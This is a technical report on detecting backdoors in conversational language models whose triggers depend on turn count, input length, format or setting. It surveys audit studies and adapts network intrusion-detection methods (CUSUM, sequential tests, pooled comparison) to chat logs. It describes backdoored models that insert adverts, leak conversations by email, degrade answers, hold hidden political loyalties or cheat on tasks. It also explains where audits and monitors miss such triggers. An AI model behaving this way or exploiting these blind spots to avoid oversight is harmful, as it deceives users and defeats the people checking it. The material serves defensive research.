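A backdoor triggered by an exact input length is much harder to find. A 50-turn conversation passes through only 50 of the 15,000 possible lengths up to its end, so it has roughly a one in 300 chance of hitting the right one, and the tester has to set the length deliberately. These backdoors sometimes fire one token early or late, so testing every third length gives some chance of triggering any of them. That takes 5,000 inputs averaging 7,500 tokens, or 37.5 million tokens in total, about as many as 98 full conversations. A company can afford this, but one test per length may not be enough, because an input that is one token off triggers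 the backdoor only some of the time.

Wen and colleagues point out that attackers can use public token counters even for many closed models. These counters are just as useful to testers. The text a tester adds to reach a given length should be relevant and harmless, so that a change in the reply is hard to attribute to the content.

### Separating turns from tokens

A payload that appears late in a conversation could depend on the turn, the length, or something that customers tend to say late in a chat. A matched comparison separates these causes by crossing few and many turns with few and many tokens, while the final request stays the same. For a payload found at turn 10, with about 3,000 tokens of history, the possible results look like this:

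| Condition behind the payload | 2 turns, 600 tokens | 2 turns, 3,000 tokens | 10 turns, 600 tokens | 10 turns, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn threshold | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
| Length threshold | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| Both together | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Either one | Absent | Present | Present | Present |

The length check that Lu and colleagues ran on their DeepSeek model covers part of this design.

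| Turn | Average input, in tokens | Payload rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,842 | 96.9% |
| 9 | 2,975 | 98.6% |
| 9 | 3,885 | 97.0% |
| 8 | 3,842 | About 0.2% |

The inputs in the last two rows differ by only about 40 tokens on average, yet the payload goes from almost never appearing to almost always appearing. This rules out total length as the main cause in this range. The test covers one model and includes no two-turn input with thousands of tokens, although the eighth-turn result suggests such an input would be unlikely to produce the payload.

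The subject of the conversation also needs to stay constant. One way is to take a finished ten-turn chat and paste it as a quoted transcript into a single message, followed by the request. The words and the token count barely change, but the conversation now has one turn. If the payload disappears, a word in the earlier exchanges is an unlikely cause. (It isn't impossible, since some backdoors react to a word only when it stands in an assistant message.)

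Clean models also change as conversations grow, often for the worse, so the tester should run the same comparison on the reference model. If m is the suspect model's average quality score and r is the reference model's, the number to examine is

Δ = [m(late) − m(early)] − [r(late) − r(early)].

If both models decline by the same amount, Δ is zero. A strongly negative Δ means the suspect model declines more than the reference model.

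Subtle payloads need more tests than adverts because one reply isn't enough to identify them. The one-sentence answers in Lu and colleagues' variant scored at least 1.9 points out of ten below the clean models' replies. If scores for ordinary replies have a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), a standard rule of thumb gives about 16 × 2² / d² replies per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups. That means 18 replies per group for a difference of 1.9 points and 400 for 0.4 points, which is about how much the scores of untriggered replies already differed on one model.

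It helps to decide in advance what will count as a finding. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set such a rule before testing 13 models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than 50% of trigger prompts and if the 95% confidence interval for its lead over a clean control was entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, even though the testers knew what each model was supposed to do. The rule works well for confirming a strong backdoor but is too strict for a search, because the tool call that appeared in 37% of medium-length conversations would have failed it.

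### Changing the format

Changing the template can show whether the payload depends on the layout of the conversation. The turn backdoors of Lu and colleagues mostly still worked when the roles were renamed, but their average success rate was only 4.6% on inputs rewritten in a foreign format. The test rewrote 60% of the inputs, so the overall success rate was still 39% to 46%, and almost all the successes came from the unchanged inputs.

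The foreign format nearly halves MMLU scores, even on clean models, so the format itself causes the damage. No company would accept it as a permanent cure. Using it as a diagnostic requires only running the tests, and customers are unaffected because they never see the format.

If a payload still appears with new role names but not in the foreign format, it probably depends on the broader layout. If it appears in both tests, the trigger is more likely to be a word, a topic or the length. The tester should keep the token count fixed so that the new format does not move the input across a length threshold.

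General confusion could also suppress a payload. One possible check is to use the system prompt to tell the model to do something harmless, such as end every reply with the company's opening hours. If the model still gives the opening hours in the foreign format but omits the advert, confusion becomes a weaker explanation.

These tests require an interface that accepts the marked-up text directly. The travel company has one because it runs the model itself. A customer who rents the assistant usually has to send a list of messages and let the provider apply the template, so pasting a transcript into one message may be the closest substitute.

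### Changing the described setting

The multi-agent backdoor that Wang and Mannby built calls for the same kind of comparison, but varying the setting instead of the turn. They also tested how well a language model could act as the auditor, and found that its performance depended heavily on how the question was worded.

The auditor, a frontier model, received 36 unlabelled outputs from one model, balanced across the settings. Wang and Mannby repeated the audit with ten random samples from the backdoored model and ten from a clean one.

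| Auditor's answer | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy is present | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is the multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The yes-or-no question was nearly useless because the auditor reported a hidden policy in almost every case. Asking the auditor to name the trigger worked because a specific answer has to match a pattern in the examples. The tester can also check that answer with new matched tests.

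Wang and Mannby call the result a proof of concept. They compared only one backdoored model with one clean model. Because they did only ten clean runs, the true rate of wrongly naming the multi-agent trigger could be as high as 26%. The backdoor was also very regular, which made the pattern easy to spot. A bigger limitation for a tester is that the examples already included both single-agent and multi-agent programs. A tester who had never thought of multi-agent systems would have given the auditor only single-agent programs, which would have shown no pattern.

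The same method should work for triggers based on turn count or length. The tester would give the auditor early and late replies, each labelled with the turn and token count, and ask which condition separates the odd replies from the rest.

Wang and Mannby only described their settings in a prompt. Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another, could help stage a real setting. The LessWrong forum post *a multi agent extension for petri* describes how the auditing model pauses the target between turns, invents tool results and changes the available tools. The auditing model can also rewind the conversation and try a different continuation, which is a convenient way to make matched pairs.

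### What automated audits find and miss

Recent audits give some idea of how well a search works when the auditor does not know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds and had an agent investigate each model. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could converse with the target model before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

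With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding summaries of Petri conversations lowered that to 30.9%, partly because agents that read them asked the target far fewer questions. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to complete as plain text, reached 58.0%. Its gains came mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models were those that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Agents succeeded on these 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The turn backdoors are also learned from example conversations, so 22.2% is probably the better guide to how often an agent would identify them, though a stronger auditor might do better.

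In one of the 14 behaviours, the model becomes drastically more cheerful as the chat goes on. The agents read Petri summaries that described the rising enthusiasm directly, but they concluded that the model was sycophantic and missed the behaviour. A plot of enthusiasm against turn number might have prevented the mistake.

The Petri conversations in that study ran for up to 15 turns, enough to pass a ninth-turn threshold. But for each model, the agent received only the 50 transcripts, out of about 318, that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour. A transcript with a polite recommendation of travel insurance might not have scored high enough to be included. The tester can add a scoring category for unrequested product recommendations, but only after suspecting that the model makes them.

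Petri now limits each scenario to 30 auditor turns by default, according to *Running Audits*, a page in Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool. The page includes an example comparing limits of 15 and 30, and lists the turn limit as one of the two main cost settings. Because the auditor can use a turn to rewind instead of starting a new exchange, testers should record the turn index the target reached in each branch rather than rely on the limit. The documentation also recommends comparing scores between runs rather than trusting absolute values, since the judging model is more consistent than it is calibrated.

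Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a harder target. Their models encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already holds suitable views. The behaviour appeared about 70% of the time in conversations designed to meet this condition. The auditors used five techniques, such as direct questions and forcing the first words of a reply, with 30 attempts per technique and model.

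No technique found anything when the auditor knew only that hidden objectives or loyalties exist, or when the auditor also knew the activation condition. Zero successes in 30 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts. Petri did not reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones until the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Even then, untrained models sometimes produced replies that looked loyal. The smallest untrained model did so in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for its trained counterpart.

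Swapping in other politicians distinguished a real loyalty from this background. In one set of tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, the politician it was loyal to produced the behaviour in 18% of attempts, and four others did so in 4% to 8%. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could test every pairing of politician and condition this way, but that the resources required would be prohibitive. For illustration, 100 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 audits per pairing would require 200,000 audits. A search for a turn threshold needs far fewer tests, because one test late in a conversation covers many turns at once.

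### Combined triggers and artificial users

A secret word removes much of that advantage. If the backdoor needs both turn nine and a word that nobody types, even 300 conversations of 50 turns will not reveal it. Testers can still find a single-token word by trying the whole vocabulary. For a model with 32,000 tokens, they would need 320 late messages with 100 candidate tokens in each, provided that the trigger accepts the word anywhere in the message. The combined trigger of Wen and colleagues requires the word at the start, which would take 32,000 messages, though each needs little computation if the shared history is cached. Phrases of several tokens are far too numerous to test this way.

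A sweep also misses backdoors that depend on conditions the tester never varied, such as the date. For example, the backdoor in *The Model Plants the Trigger* also needs a harmful request, so benign conversations of any length would not activate it.

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of tests. Five turn positions, five lengths, three formats, two settings and two dates make 300 combinations, or 17,700 tests at 59 per combination. Software testers cover every pair of values instead. Here 25 well-chosen combinations can do that, which reduces the total to 1,475 tests. This method could still miss a backdoor that needs three particular values at once.

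Most long test conversations also rely on a language model to play the user, and these simulated users are more agreeable than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) used 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains and found that simulated users also missed behaviour specific to some domains.

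Realism may not matter much when testing for a pure turn trigger, since the turn count doesn't depend on what the user says. It matters more for a trigger that depends on the setting, because the model might recognise that it is being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri coding audit and one from real use. The judge mistook the audit for the real one in only 4.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Supplying Petri with real system prompts, tools and code raised this to 32.8%. The target model's rate of cheating on the tasks did not change significantly, so more realistic tests don't necessarily produce different behaviour. Similar attempts to make ordinary chat audits more realistic failed.

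With its customers' permission, the travel company can replay the user messages from long, real conversations, in their original order, to the suspect model and the reference model. Some messages won't fit the new replies, but this is better than using a simulator because the turn counts, message lengths and changes of subject come from actual customers.

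## Setting up stateful anomaly detection on conversations

Once the travel company's assistant is in use, its customers hold more long conversations than any tester could run. The company can monitor these live or from its logs, but judging each reply on its own reveals little, because a polite sentence about travel insurance looks harmless.

Network security has a similar problem. Signature-based detection compares each event, such as a data packet or a log entry, with a list of known threats. In NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2007) explain that this method keeps no record of earlier requests, so it misses attacks that span several events when no single event reveals the attack. A stateful detector does keep a record. Network researchers have built several kinds since the 1980s, and each has a counterpart for conversations.

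### What to monitor

Recent stateful monitors for chatbots are designed mainly to detect hostile users. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) combines the attack scores of individual turns into one score for the conversation. A plain average would give a 20-turn attack the same score as a single suspicious turn, so the formula also accounts for how persistent the suspicious turns are. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tracks how far a conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model has begun to refuse less often.

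With a structural trigger, the user behaves normally, so a score for hostile messages won't detect it. Of these signals, only the refusal trend applies directly, because it measures the model's behaviour. The monitor should therefore record features of the model's replies.

| Feature of the reply | What to record | Payload it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Tool, recipient, and whether the user asked for the action | A leaked conversation |
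| Refusals | Whether the model declined | Refusal of ordinary requests, or sudden compliance with harmful ones |
| Length | Tokens in the reply, compared with a reference model's reply | Answers cut to one sentence |
| Quality | A grade from a judge model with the same instructions at every turn | Poorer answers |
| Improbability | The average surprise of the reply's tokens under a reference model | Adverts and other fixed text |

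The last feature is the improbability score from the search of the training data. For a reply with tokens y_1 to y_n after the history D_t, it is

u_t = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_ref(y_i | D_t, y_<i),

where p_ref is the probability under the reference model. Suppose that ordinary replies average 1.0 on this measure, with a standard deviation of 0.25 (all numbers invented). At turn nine, a 100-token reply devotes 30 tokens to the insurance advert, and those tokens average 3.5. The whole reply scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.75, which is three standard deviations above normal.

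By turn ten, the history already contains the advert, so the reference model gives a repeat a higher probability and the score drops. This doesn't happen if the company puts the reference model's answers into the history, as in the controlled tests.

A classifier given all these features may learn only the length of the conversation. Mishra and colleagues describe a dataset in which every harmful conversation had three user turns and all the rest had one, so a rule based on length alone separated them perfectly. Conversations with a turn-nine payload are all long, so the normal conversations in the training set must be equally long.

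### Profiles of normal behaviour

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed keeping a statistical profile of each computer user's usual behaviour and flagging departures from it. In one of the simplest versions, the profile stores the mean and standard deviation of a quantity, such as daily logins, and the system flags any value more than d standard deviations from the mean. At most 1/d² of values lie that far out, whatever the distribution. For d = 4, that is at most 6.25%, and for a normal distribution it is only about one value in 16,000.

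The company can build the same kind of profile for each feature of the replies. It then measures every new value in standard deviations from the mean, which puts length, quality and improbability on one scale.

Scarfone and Mell warn that a profile can include the activity it is meant to catch. This happens if an attack is already under way when the company collects its baseline, or if the attack grows so slowly that a self-updating profile adjusts to it.

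This mistake is easy to make when the trigger is a turn number. Customers write differently late in a chat, so the company might sensibly build a separate profile for each turn. But if it builds them from the backdoored assistant's own logs, nearly every reply in the turn-nine profile will contain the advert, and the monitor won't flag it. The company can avoid this by building the profiles from a reference model's replies, or by comparing turn nine with turn eight instead of with past replies at turn nine.

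A fixed profile also goes out of date. A rail strike, for instance, could fill the logs with long, unusual conversations about refunds. A new version of the assistant also needs new profiles.

### Rules about what may follow what

Some payloads can be detected without a profile because they break a rule. In stateful protocol analysis, the detector follows a connection through its permitted states. Scarfone and Mell use the File Transfer Protocol (FTP) as an example. A new session starts in an unauthenticated state, where a user may do little except ask for help or supply a name and password. After the server accepts the password, dozens of other commands become normal. A command that is harmless after login can therefore be suspicious before it, so the detector must match each login attempt with the server's response to determine the session's state.

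The travel company can write a similar protocol for its email tool. The assistant may send an email only after a customer has asked for one, and each request permits one email.

| Event | State before the event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for the hotel list by email | No request open | State changes to "request open" |
| Assistant calls the email tool | Request open | Call goes ahead; state returns to "no request open" |
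| Assistant calls the email tool | No request open | Violation |

The third event breaks the rule the first time it occurs, so the company can detect it without statistics, a profile of normal behaviour or a second case. The email-leaking backdoor of Wen and colleagues would break this rule with its first unrequested call, whatever conversation length triggered it. If the software holds each call until it has checked the state, it can also stop the email from being sent.

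The difficult part is deciding whether the customer asked for an email. "Could you send me that?" might mean an email or just another message in the chat, and a language model will sometimes misinterpret such requests. A confirmation button is more reliable because the software can then record the request without interpreting it.

A carefully designed payload could wait for a genuine request and add a second recipient, so the rule should also check the details of the call. Protocol analysers already make such checks. Scarfone and Mell note that a username of 1,000 characters is suspicious if usernames can have at most 20. The company could likewise reject an email to an unknown recipient, or one containing the whole conversation when the customer asked only for train times.

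Protocol analysis cannot detect an attack that stays within the rules. No protocol forbids a short answer or a recommendation, and a rule against all recommendations would make a travel assistant useless.

If nobody has written a protocol, the monitor can learn one from examples. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, did this with system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They slid a short window along the calls of a normally running program and recorded in a database which calls followed each call, and at what distance. They then counted the combinations in a new run that were not in the database. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

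For the mail program sendmail, 112 varied test messages generated more than 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 database entries. Successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program then produced mismatch rates of 0.3% to 5.3%. These rates are low, but normal runs of sendmail produced almost no mismatches once the database was complete.

The travel assistant also has a limited set of actions. A user message leads to a search or a reply, a search leads to a reply, and a reply leads to the next user message. An email call between a search and a reply would stand out if the database contained no such sequence. An advert inside the reply would go undetected because it doesn't change the sequence of actions. For much the same reason, Forrest and colleagues expected to miss attacks that use only normal system calls.

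A short window also doesn't record where in the conversation it occurred, so a sequence that is common at turn two but strange at turn nine would pass. Recording the turn number with each action would fix this, but the company would need many more normal conversations to fill the database.

### Adding up small deviations

Some payloads make each reply only slightly unusual. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a quality-control method from the 1950s, detects these by adding up small deviations until their total is significant.

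Wang, Zhang and Shin (2002) used it in *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* to detect a common attack that disables servers. In a SYN flood, the attacker requests many connections and never completes them, until the server has no room for genuine ones. A normal connection opens with a SYN packet and usually closes with a FIN packet. The detector counts both over 20-second periods and takes the difference, which stays small in normal traffic, even during bursts. Dividing the difference by the average number of FIN packets lets the same settings work on large and small networks.

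Conversations need a similar adjustment. Reply length varies greatly with the question, so the monitor should use the difference in length between the assistant's reply and a reference model's reply to the same history. A complicated question will tend to lengthen both.

Let x_t be the deviation at turn t, in standard deviations. The running sum starts at zero and follows

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k),

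with an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k removes a fixed amount at every turn, so ordinary variation doesn't build up. The reset to zero prevents a long run of normal replies from pushing the sum so low that a later payload has to cancel it out first.

Here is an invented run with k = 1.5 and h = 4, for an advert that starts at turn nine.

| Turn | x_t | x_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
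| 6 | −0.4 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The slightly odd reply at turn seven leaves no trace by turn eight, but the three adverts add up to an alarm.

Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. With a shift of 3 and k = 1.5, the sum grows by 1.5 per turn on average and passes 4 at the third affected reply, turn 11. With a shift of 0.5 and k = 0.25, it grows by 0.25 per turn and doesn't pass 4 until the seventeenth affected reply, turn 25, when most of the company's customers have already left.

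That calculation ignores random variation, which can push the sum over the threshold early. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund includes it:

average number of turns to an alarm ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²),

where d is the average growth per turn and b = h + 1.166. Without a payload, d is −k, and the formula gives the average time between false alarms. It assumes that deviations are independent and bell-shaped and that the sum starts at zero.

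| Shift | k | h | Alarm without random variation | Average delay with it | Average turns between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | Turn 11 | 3 turns | About a million |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | Turn 25 | 13 turns | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.6 | Turn 43 | 31 turns | About 1,000 |

For the small shift, random variation shortens the average delay from 17 turns to 13, but with the same settings the monitor also raises a false alarm every 77 turns. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but more than doubles the delay. *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (Siris and Papagalou, 2004) evaluates detectors on detection probability, false alarms and delay together. A company should do the same, because it can always improve one of these measures by worsening another.

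### Why a sequential test can clear a conversation too early

The sequential probability ratio test also adds up evidence, but it can end with a finding that nothing is wrong. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied it to port scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses in search of a vulnerable server. Each attempt moves a remote computer's score towards "scanner" or "benign", and the test ends when the score reaches either limit.

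Gu, Zhang and Lee (2008), in *BotSniffer*, used the same test to find botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one operator's control. Let θ_1 be the probability of a suspicious event if the attack is real, and θ_0 its probability otherwise. The score changes by

ln(θ_1/θ_0) if the event occurs, and ln((1 − θ_1)/(1 − θ_0)) if it does not.

The test raises an alarm at ln((1 − β)/α) and gives the all-clear at ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and β is the acceptable miss rate. Gu and colleagues chose α = 0.005 and β = 0.01, which gives limits of about 5.29 and −4.60.

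Suppose the event is an unrequested product recommendation, with invented values of θ_1 = 0.8 and θ_0 = 0.05. Each recommendation adds 2.77 to the score and each clean reply subtracts 1.56. After three clean replies, the score is −4.67, so the test stops and classifies the conversation as clean, six turns before the recommendation appears. The test assumes that a conversation is either affected throughout or not at all, but a turn trigger changes the behaviour partway through. CUSUM suits this case better because its sum resets to zero and monitoring continues.

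BotSniffer has a similar weakness, since a server can behave well until the detector adds it to a list of trusted addresses. Gu and colleagues suggest removing each address from the list after a short, random time.

The sequential test works if each observation comes from a different conversation. The company can give it only ninth replies, one per customer, so that the probability of an advert stays the same from one observation to the next. With the figures above, the test would raise an alarm after about three customers on average. If the advert appeared in 10% of ninth replies, compared with a normal rate of 5%, the test would need about 250 customers.

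### Comparing conversations at the same turn

BotSniffer's main idea is to compare computers within a group. Infected computers receive the same orders, so they tend to act together. The system groups computers that contact the same server and divides time into short windows. It then checks whether a large share of a group, for example half, starts scanning the network or sending spam in the same window. A second check tests whether the messages sent by the group's computers resemble one another.

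BotSniffer detected all eight botnets in the tests, five of which the researchers had built or modified themselves. In about 189 days of ordinary chat traffic, it wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers. All 11 false alarms came from a fallback method that examines one computer on its own instead of comparing a group.

For a chat service, pooled detection groups all conversations with the same version of the assistant and sorts the replies by turn instead of date. Customers start their chats at different hours, but a turn trigger affects every conversation at the same turn, so sorting by turn lines up effects that sorting by date would scatter.

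The similarity check carries over as well. BotSniffer counts the pairs of adjacent letters that two messages share:

similarity = 2 × shared pairs / total pairs in both messages.

The ninth replies in different customers' conversations deal with breakfast, luggage or refunds, so they should have little in common. If they all contain the same advert, comparing them sentence by sentence will find it. This comparison would miss a payload that made the replies shorter but kept them relevant.

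Averages can reveal that kind of payload. Take m conversations, and suppose that their scores at each turn vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the average at turn nine and the average at turn eight has a standard error of √(2/m). A shift of δ is therefore

z = δ / √(2/m)

standard errors in size. For 128 conversations, the standard error is 0.125, so a shift of 0.5 is four standard errors. CUSUM on a single conversation would need until turn 25 or so to detect the same shift. The pooled comparison needs no reply beyond turn nine.

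The gain grows with the square root of the number of conversations. The 0.5 shift equals one standard error with 8 conversations, two with 32, and eight with 512.

Both averages should come from the same conversations. Many chats that end at turn two are quick questions, so comparing all second replies with all ninth replies would partly compare different kinds of customer. Using the same conversations also tends to reduce noise, because a customer who gets long answers at turn eight will probably get them at turn nine too.

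Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives a similar limit for accuracy, where each reply is either right or wrong. If the monitor averages W turns from each of m conversations, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is

δ ≥ (z_(1−α) σ_0 + z_π σ_1) / √(mW).

Here σ_0 and σ_1 are the standard deviations of a single result before and after the drop, α is the false-alarm rate, π is the desired chance of detection, and the z values come from the normal distribution. With 80% initial accuracy, a 20-turn window, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, one conversation is enough to detect a drop of 24 percentage points. Detecting a drop of 10 points takes six conversations, and a drop of 5 points takes 18. The formula treats replies as independent, so a real monitor would need a somewhat larger drop.

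Only the product mW matters in this formula, so one turn from each of 360 conversations gives the same precision as 20 turns from each of 18. With single turns, the company also doesn't have to wait for a 20-turn window to fill after the payload starts.

### Lining up by tokens

Grouping replies by turn works poorly for a length trigger because conversations reach the threshold at different turns. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of conversations cross it at each turn from 5 to 14. A payload that shifts affected replies by 0.5 then raises the overall average by only 0.05 from one turn to the next. With 128 conversations, that increase is 0.4 standard errors, which is too small to notice.

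The company should therefore sort the replies a second time, by context length. All affected replies then fall on one side of the threshold, so the full 0.5 shift reappears.

Sorting by tokens requires choosing a bin width. If each exchange is 300 tokens long, a conversation contributes about one reply to each 300-token bin, but only one to every sixth 50-token bin. Narrow bins therefore locate the threshold more precisely but contain fewer replies. A wide bin may straddle the threshold, which splits the shift into two smaller steps. The company can search with wide bins first, then use narrower ones around any jump.

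Running both sorts also helps identify the cause. A sharp step by turn with a gradual rise by tokens suggests a turn trigger, and the reverse suggests a length trigger. The matched tests described earlier can then confirm the cause.

### Allowing for many comparisons

A monitor that compares each turn with the one before, up to turn 50, makes 49 comparisons. For five features, that is 245.

Dividing the 5% significance level by 245, as in the search of the training data, raises the detection threshold from about two standard errors to 3.7. On average, the 0.5 shift among 128 conversations only slightly exceeds this threshold, so random variation would cause the monitor to miss it nearly 40% of the time. With 256 conversations, the monitor would miss it about 3% of the time.

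Repeating the search every day for a month brings the total to 7,350 comparisons and raises the threshold for detection to 4.5 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the company needs about 166 conversations for a single day's search, and only about 230 per day with the monthly threshold.

A less resource-intensive method is to find a suspicious turn in one day's conversations and check that turn in the next day's, similar to splitting the training data into halves. With 128 conversations on the second day, that single test would almost certainly detect a real shift of 0.5.

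### Periodic triggers

Infected computers often contact their operator at regular intervals. A detector can find this with autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself:

r_ℓ = Σ_t (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+ℓ) − x̄) / Σ_t (x_t − x̄)².

Here x̄ is the average of the series and ℓ is the delay. If something happens every five minutes, r_ℓ is high at a delay of five minutes. Gu and colleagues found that this method detected bots with a regular schedule but failed when the bots waited for random periods, while the group comparison detected both.

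A backdoor that fires on every third turn also has a regular schedule, but a conversation is usually too short for autocorrelation to detect it. If the score in a 12-turn conversation were one on every third turn and zero on the rest, the lag-3 autocorrelation, r_3, would be 0.75. Chance alone can produce values up to about 0.58, so the pattern would be just visible. If the payload instead shifts a noisy score by one standard deviation, r_3 averages only about 0.1, well within the range of chance.

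Pooling solves this too, because the count starts at turn 1 in every conversation. The payloads line up at turns 3, 6, 9 and 12, and averaging across conversations removes most of the noise. With 128 conversations, a shift of one standard deviation puts the turn 3 average eight standard errors above the turn 2 average. The company should examine each turn separately, since comparing the average of turns 1 to 8 with the average of turns 9 to 16 would nearly cancel out the pattern.

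### Where these methods fail

CUSUM and the comparison of neighbouring turns both need normal replies before the payload starts. If the company's system prompt is 800 tokens long and the trigger is a context of 700 tokens or more, the payload is active from the first reply and there is no later change for a monitor to detect. The company then needs an outside baseline, such as a reference model's replies to the same messages.

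A clean model can cause a similar problem. In Şenol's long conversations, accuracy started to fall within the first few turns, including in the conversations meant to show normal behaviour. Şenol therefore recommends checking that the reference period does not contain the decline the detector is meant to find.

Pooled data may also contain too few long conversations. If only 1% of chats reach turn 20 (another invented figure), 1,200 chats supply 12 replies at that turn, and a shift of 0.5 there is only 1.2 standard errors. The company would need about 16,600 chats to collect the 166 conversations of that length required for a single day's search. It can combine several weeks of logs, if the assistant has not changed over that period, or replay customers' messages to produce more long conversations.

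Gradual payloads don't produce the sharp step that these comparisons detect. If answer quality falls by 0.05 standard deviations per turn after turn eight, each turn looks almost the same as the last. Comparing turn eight with turn 18 shows a drop of 0.5 standard deviations, but ordinary conversations also change over ten turns. The company must therefore subtract the change in a reference model, as in the controlled tests. If the payload may be steering the conversation, as in the counselling attack, the comparison should also include the first replies after the suspected onset.

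Pooling is also weak against a trigger that few customers meet, such as an exact length or a secret word. If one conversation in 300 contains a payload that shifts its score by 3, the average moves by only 0.01, and the company would need 320,000 conversations to detect that change at four standard errors. Looking for individual extremes would work better. CUSUM can find a large shift that lasts several turns in one conversation, and the email rule catches even a single unrequested call.

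## How well stateful detection works on conversations

There appears to be no published test of a stateful detector on a model with a turn or length trigger. Lu and colleagues tried message filters and changes to the weights and chat template against their turn backdoors. Wen and colleagues tried ONION, BAIT and STRIP against their length backdoors. These defences keep no record of earlier turns, so their results don't show how CUSUM or pooled detection would perform.

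The closest experiment is probably *STAR* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect backdoors in models that reason step by step. It skips the first tokens, whose probabilities are erratic, then adds up small deviations in the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The sum covers a single reasoning trace, but a monitor for the travel assistant would have to carry the sum from one reply to the next.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from monitors that look for hostile users.

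### Monitors for hostile users

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the attempt over several messages, each of which may look harmless.

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector for such attacks, developed at the company Highflame. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, e_t, that represents its intent. A recurrent network then updates a running summary of the conversation:

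h_t = RNN(h_{t−1}, e_t)

A classifier reads both the summary and the latest message, so it can react to a slow build-up or to a single blatant request. The researchers tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
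| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

These rates imply that DeepContext flagged about 28 of the 800 benign conversations, or 3.5%.

It is less clear how much of DeepContext's lead comes from memory. DeepContext was already better at judging single messages, where there is nothing to remember, scoring 0.98 on one benchmark to Llama Prompt Guard 2's 0.59. Its training data also included other samples from some of the collections that supplied the test. Comparing DeepContext with and without its running summary would measure the effect of memory more fairly, but the published comparison doesn't include a version without the summary.

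*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies a different problem, measuring how many tokens a model writes after it starts making things up before a detector notices. Adding up evidence over time accounted for about a quarter of the improvement over a simple baseline, and a better score for each token accounted for most of the rest. If the same holds for conversations, a company should put more effort into measuring each reply well than into choosing between CUSUM and its alternatives.

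Seeing more of a conversation does not necessarily help a model judge it. Albrethsen and colleagues had four language models judge conversations, either in full or from only the last five turns. Three scored lower with the full conversation, and the fourth scored the same.

The Peak + Accumulation formula by Corll needs no language model at all. It searches each user or tool message for suspicious phrases, such as a claim that an administrator has approved the request, and gives each message a score between 0 and 1. The score for the conversation is

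peak + 0.45 × (share of messages with a match) + 0.15 × (kinds of phrase found − 1),

with bonuses for steadily rising scores and for repeated messages. The alarm threshold is 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, although none would raise an alarm alone.

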